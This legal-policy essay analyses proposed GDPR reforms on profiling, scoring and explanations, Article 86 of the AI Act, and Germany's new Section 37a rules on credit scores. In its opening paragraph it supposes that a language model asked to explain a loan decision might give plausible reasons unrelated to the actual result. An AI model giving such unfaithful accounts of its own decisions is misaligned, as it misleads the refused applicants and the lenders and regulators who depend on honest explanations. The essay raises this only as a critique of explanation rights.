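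A statement of what would have changed the outcome avoids this problem. The lender can change one entry, run the model again and truthfully report that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, without assigning a weight to anything. This is a reason to prefer the approach that the Court suggested, and that Roßnagel and Geminn had proposed for complaints, to the weights in their draft. But such statements have limits too. In the example, she would also have got the loan if she had kept her old job, and the lender can choose which of the two answers to give her. If it retrains the model next month, the answer may be out of date. The answer also doesn't show whether the model's decisions are fair in general. And if a language model made the decision and the lender asked it to explain why, it might give plausible reasons that had little to do with the result.

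The rule that complexity is no excuse would therefore require a company that cannot truthfully explain a model's decisions to use a simpler model, although Roßnagel and Geminn don't say this explicitly. This seems reasonable for consumer credit, since lenders have long used scorecards, though a simpler model may be somewhat less accurate.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems covered, which include most AI systems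 that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. The organisation need only have based its decision on the system's output, so a bank would owe an explanation even if a loan officer had considered the score and made up his own mind. Roßnagel and Geminn want the GDPR to cover such decisions too. In other respects, Article 86 gives people less than their draft does. It doesn't mention criteria or weights, and a simple scorecard may not count as AI. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on Article 15 of the GDPR.

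Applicants may also have to wait for it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The purpose was to have the necessary standards and support in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

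It is less clear whether Article 86 moved with them. It belongs to a different chapter from the high-risk obligations, so on a strict reading it may have applied since August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. A bank could therefore argue that its software does not legally count as high-risk until then. The Act also has a grace period for systems already in use, which might exempt an old scoring system for longer. For now, a refused applicant is much safer relying on Article 15.

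## What rules does he find missing for profiling, scoring and machine learning?

An explanation reaches the applicant only after a company has profiled and scored her. Roßnagel and Geminn also want the law to specify when a company may do this and which data it may use. They find hardly any such rules in the GDPR, and they blame what they call the regulation's risk neutrality.

### Risk neutrality

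The GDPR sets the same principles, grounds for processing and rights whether a craftsman keeps a list of his customers or a company runs an AI system on the data of millions. Roßnagel and Geminn concede that it takes account of risk in some places, but say it does so only to reduce the burden on those who process data. That is a little unfair, because Article 35 adds to the burden on controllers that plan to profile people extensively and base serious decisions on the results. They must assess the dangers in advance. But an impact assessment mostly affects how a company profiles people. Whether it may profile them at all usually depends on Article 6, which doesn't mention profiling.

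They worry most about the legitimate interest ground in Article 6, because the company itself weighs its interests against the person's. They expect companies to overestimate how much they need the data and underestimate what people stand to lose. A court can correct the result only after the person has found out about the processing and sued, and by then the harm may have happened. They want the legislature to do the weighing in advance for common situations such as advertising and profiling, and for common business models such as search engines and social media.

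Roßnagel and Geminn trace the missing rules to the GDPR's technology neutrality. Under Recital 15, protection should not depend on the techniques a company uses, so that nobody can escape the rules by switching techniques. They accept this aim and agree that a law should not regulate individual products, which change too fast. But they think it can regulate functions that are risky whichever product performs them, such as tracking, facial recognition, profiling and scoring. For example, a rule about cookies misses a website that recognises visitors by their browser settings, while a rule about tracking covers both.

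They would apply the same thinking to private life. The GDPR fully exempts purely personal and household activities, and they would keep this exemption only where the risk is low. Someone who ran facial recognition on every visitor to his flat might then have to follow some of the rules.

There is still a good case for abstract rules. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it applied to chatbots built on large language models as soon as companies released them, although its drafters did not have them in mind. By contrast, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which sorts systems by use and level of risk, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the legislature had to add one during the negotiations. Specific rules also lead to disputes about what counts as a given function. For example, a company whose software ranks job applicants might argue that the software only sorts documents.

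These objections would be decisive against replacing the general rules, but Roßnagel and Geminn want to add to them. A technology not covered by a rule on profiling would still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR. Somebody would have to keep the list of risky functions up to date, however, and the EU legislature is slow.

### A ban on profiling with exceptions

In 2019 Roßnagel and Geminn proposed making profiling unlawful unless it falls under a defined exception, and they repeated the proposal in 2024. The GDPR already treats sensitive data this way. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion and so on, but lists ten exceptions, such as explicit consent and medical care.

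The change would most affect companies that rely on legitimate interests. At present, an online shop may start estimating its visitors' incomes if it considers its own interests strong enough. Under a ban, it could do so only for a purpose on the legislature's list.

The 2024 paper contains no draft of the list of exceptions, although the effect of the ban would depend almost entirely on it. Profiling, as Article 4(4) defines it, includes credit scores, secret estimates of people's political views, a bank's search for stolen cards, hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and a bookshop's recommendations of crime novels to people who have bought them before. The ban would stop useful services if the list were short and change little if it were long. If consent were an exception, as it is in Article 9, many websites would ask for it in the banner they already show.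 A ban on only the riskier kinds of profiling would fit the paper's diagnosis better, since a ban that covers the bookshop and the credit agency alike is itself risk-neutral.

Roßnagel and Geminn do propose wording for the rule on children. Recital 38 calls for specific protection when companies use children's data for marketing or to create personality or user profiles. Roßnagel and Geminn would move this protection into Article 8(1), which sets the age from which children can consent to online services using their data. They would add a sentence saying that the consent rule "shall not apply" to marketing and profiles.

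They describe the result as a prohibition, but the recital doesn't demand one, and their wording doesn't achieve one because Article 8(1) concerns only consent. A toy shop that profiles 12-year-olds on the ground of its legitimate interests doesn't need their consent, so the new sentence would not affect it. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter but covers a narrower field. It forbids online platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors, whatever legal ground the platform relies on.

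### The proposed Article 22(4)

Roßnagel and Geminn did draft a rule for scores. Their new Article 22(4) would restrict the data used to calculate, for an automated decision, how likely a person is to behave in a certain way. The data would have to be "verifiably significant for the calculation of the probability of the particular behavior", as shown by a scientifically recognised statistical method. The test comes from Section 31 of the BDSG, which applied it to scores for decisions about contracts. The new version would also cover, for instance, an authority's prediction that someone will claim a benefit they are not entitled to.

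The test would stop companies from using data on a hunch. A lender could not lower the scores of applicants who type their names in capital letters unless it could show that such applicants repay less often. But the test only covers accuracy, and an accurate prediction can still be unfair.

In an invented example, 4% of borrowers in postcode A fail to repay their loans, compared with 8% in postcode B. With enough borrowers, this difference makes the postcode statistically relevant, so the lender may use it. If the lender considers nothing else and refuses everyone whose risk is above 6%, it turns away all applicants from B, although 92% of them would have repaid. If 70% of the town's ethnic minority live in B, compared with 20% of everyone else, and both groups apply at the same rate, the lender refuses 70% of minority applicants and 20% of the others without ever recording anyone's ethnic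 origin. A refused minority applicant might have a claim under anti-discrimination law, but the new Article 22(4) would not help her.

Section 31 at least addressed this danger. It barred companies from basing a score on address data alone and required them to tell people before using their addresses. Roßnagel and Geminn quote both conditions in a footnote but leave them out of their draft.

They also leave open how much a fact must contribute. Once the lender knows an applicant's income and debts, her postcode might raise her estimated risk only from 5% to 5.2%. With millions of records, a statistician can detect such a difference reliably, but it hardly justifies using the postcode. In a learned model, facts may also matter only in combination. The woman in the earlier example was refused the loan because she had both moved house and started a new job, though neither fact mattered alone.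 Whether moving house is "significant" then depends on whether one tests it separately or as part of the model.

The largest gap is that the draft covers only predictions of future behaviour. This leaves out software that infers that a customer is pregnant or depressed, and systems that rate how well a CV fits a job. A language model that reads a loan application and recommends refusing it may never produce a probability. The rest of Article 22 could still apply to decisions based on such results, but the requirement of relevant data would not. Roßnagel and Geminn could close most of this gap by replacing "future behavior" with "personal aspects", the term in the GDPR's definition of profiling.

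### The hearing of June 2024

German law has since gone further than their draft. After the SCHUFA judgment, the federal government proposed replacing Section 31 with a new Section 37a. A parliamentary committee heard ten experts on the bill on 24 June 2024, including Roßnagel, whom the Social Democrats (SPD) had nominated. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2024), the transcript of the hearing, lists him as speaking for the Datenschutzkonferenz, which he chaired at the time. His evidence was thus the common position of the German authorities, which they had set out in a written statement of 12 April.

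He welcomed the bill's approach, which was to exclude certain data from scoring altogether, among them addresses and bank account data. On behalf of the authorities, he asked for five additions:

- The law should also exclude age and sex.
- Its definition of social networks should cover services such as X and Telegram.
- The ban on payment data should extend to the purpose, parties, time and place of each payment.
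- Companies should need a procedure to keep the data correct and up to date.
- An independent body should certify the statistical method.

The draft Article 22(4) that he and Geminn had published two months earlier contains none of this. It leaves the question of postcodes to statisticians, whereas the authorities' approach addresses it directly.

Two law professors nominated by the conservative CDU/CSU thought the bill went too far. Boris Paal of the Technical University of Munich argued that Germany may make exceptions only for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, but Section 37a would regulate the creation and use of scores in general. Meinhard Schröder of Passau agreed, because calculating a probability does not necessarily affect anyone seriously. He added that the GDPR already settles when companies may use sensitive data in automated decisions, so Germany could not forbid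 it outright. He also saw no reason to protect a public Facebook page more than any other public website.

Gregor Thüsing of Bonn, another CDU/CSU nominee, had the best reply. He said that Germany could refuse to allow these automated decisions, so it may attach almost any conditions if it allows them. This argument is convincing for scores that count as automated decisions, but it doesn't justify rules for those that don't. Thüsing's Bonn colleague Luisa Specht-Riemenschneider thought that courts could solve the problem by reading the section narrowly.

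But as she pointed out herself, a narrow reading means that payment services such as PayPal and Klarna can rely on the contract exception in Article 22(2)(a), and Section 37a then doesn't apply to them. This is a strong argument for changing the GDPR instead, as Roßnagel and Geminn want to do. Their proposed Article 22(4) would apply whichever exception a company used, and the EU legislature isn't limited to the powers that the GDPR leaves to member states.

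Johannes Müller, speaking for the vzbv, the consumer federation that had commissioned the 2019 report, gave a reason for excluding data that a relevance test does not cover. Once companies have to disclose their criteria, people will adapt to them, and might choose their shops, address or social media activity to improve their scores. Roßnagel and Geminn had wanted people to know the criteria precisely so that they could adapt. Müller's point shows that this is only desirable if the criteria concern behaviour that a lender should be allowed to influence, such as paying bills on time.

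### Section 37a

The 2024 bill lapsed when that parliament ended early. In April 2026, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD revived the scoring rule by adding it to a bill on consumer credit. The Bundestag legal affairs committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains the text and the reasons for it. The act, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), dates from 12 May and appeared in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, on 18 May. The committee had set 20 November 2026 as the start date, to give companies and credit agencies time to adapt. Unless a later amendment moved the date, Section 37a has applied since then.

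It allows companies to base automated decisions about contracts on scores, even without the person's consent, but attaches conditions. Companies may not score minors or use sensitive data, age, sex, names, addresses, data from social networks or information about payments into and out of bank accounts. Any other data must pass the statistical test from Section 31. A credit agency may count an unpaid debt only if there is good evidence for it. For example, a court judgment is enough, as are two written reminders if the first is at least four weeks old and the debtor was warned by the creditor about a possible entry and didn't dispute the debt. People can also ask for the main criteria and their weights, and can demand that a human decide.

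The Bundestag committee found the old rule on addresses too weak because it did not sufficiently account for the risk of discrimination and companies could get around it by adding other data to the address. The lender in the invented example would now have to leave the postcode out. Companies may still compare addresses to detect fraud.

The authorities got only some of what Roßnagel had asked for:

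| Request of June 2024 | Section 37a |
|---|---|
| Exclude age and sex | Yes, and names as well |
| Cover X and Telegram | Unclear; the committee refers to the EU's consumer credit directive for the meaning of "social networks" |
| Specify the excluded payment details | No, though "information about" payments is a broad term |
| Require a procedure for correct, current data | No |
| Require independent certification | No |

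Excluding age and sex is probably the most valuable of these changes, but it doesn't remove their influence. The length of someone's credit history reveals a good deal about their age, and years of part-time work are a clue to their sex. A machine-learning model with hundreds of such facts can partly infer both characteristics. Detecting this would involve comparing the scores of men and women, which Section 37a doesn't require.

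Companies can also still rely on consent. The far-right AfD, which voted against the bill in committee, concluded that the section would achieve little, arguing that borrowers would agree to the use of more data to get better terms. The point about consent is sound, whether or not one accepts the conclusion.

The right to a human decision may be modest in practice. To estimate the costs, the Bundestag committee assumed that people make eight million requests a year to credit agencies and similar companies, that 5% of them receive an answer that is not wholly positive, and that 5% of these contest it, which makes 20,000 cases. It allowed 15 minutes for each case, including finding the data and writing a reply, which leaves little time to reconsider a score. Industry saw little new in the duty to answer requests, apart from having to store the necessary information for a year.

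### Who checks the model?

The lack of certification affects Roßnagel's own office in particular, because it supervises SCHUFA. At the hearing, a Green member of parliament asked him what certification would add. He answered that the authorities employ lawyers and computer scientists but no statisticians with expertise in scoring, and could not justify hiring any for this purpose. He wanted a specialised body to examine the methods and reach a binding result. Without one, his staff must either judge for themselves whether a method is scientifically sound and whether each kind of data is relevant, or trust the credit agency's own account.

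Roßnagel and Geminn would like outside checks on other risky systems too. They point to cars and medical devices, which need approval before they can be sold, and to proposals for a body that would similarly examine high-risk decision-making systems. It would check the quality of the data and the statistical models, and whether the results are comprehensible and free of discrimination. They write that the AI Act took up this approach "to some extent".

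The AI Act offers only limited protection in credit scoring. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use suitable data, examine them for bias and document how the system works. But providers of credit scoring systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to confirm it. After this year's postponement, these duties will not apply until December 2027. Banking supervisors do approve some banks' risk models in advance, but they do this to make sure that the bank holds enough capital, so an approved model can still treat applicants unfairly.
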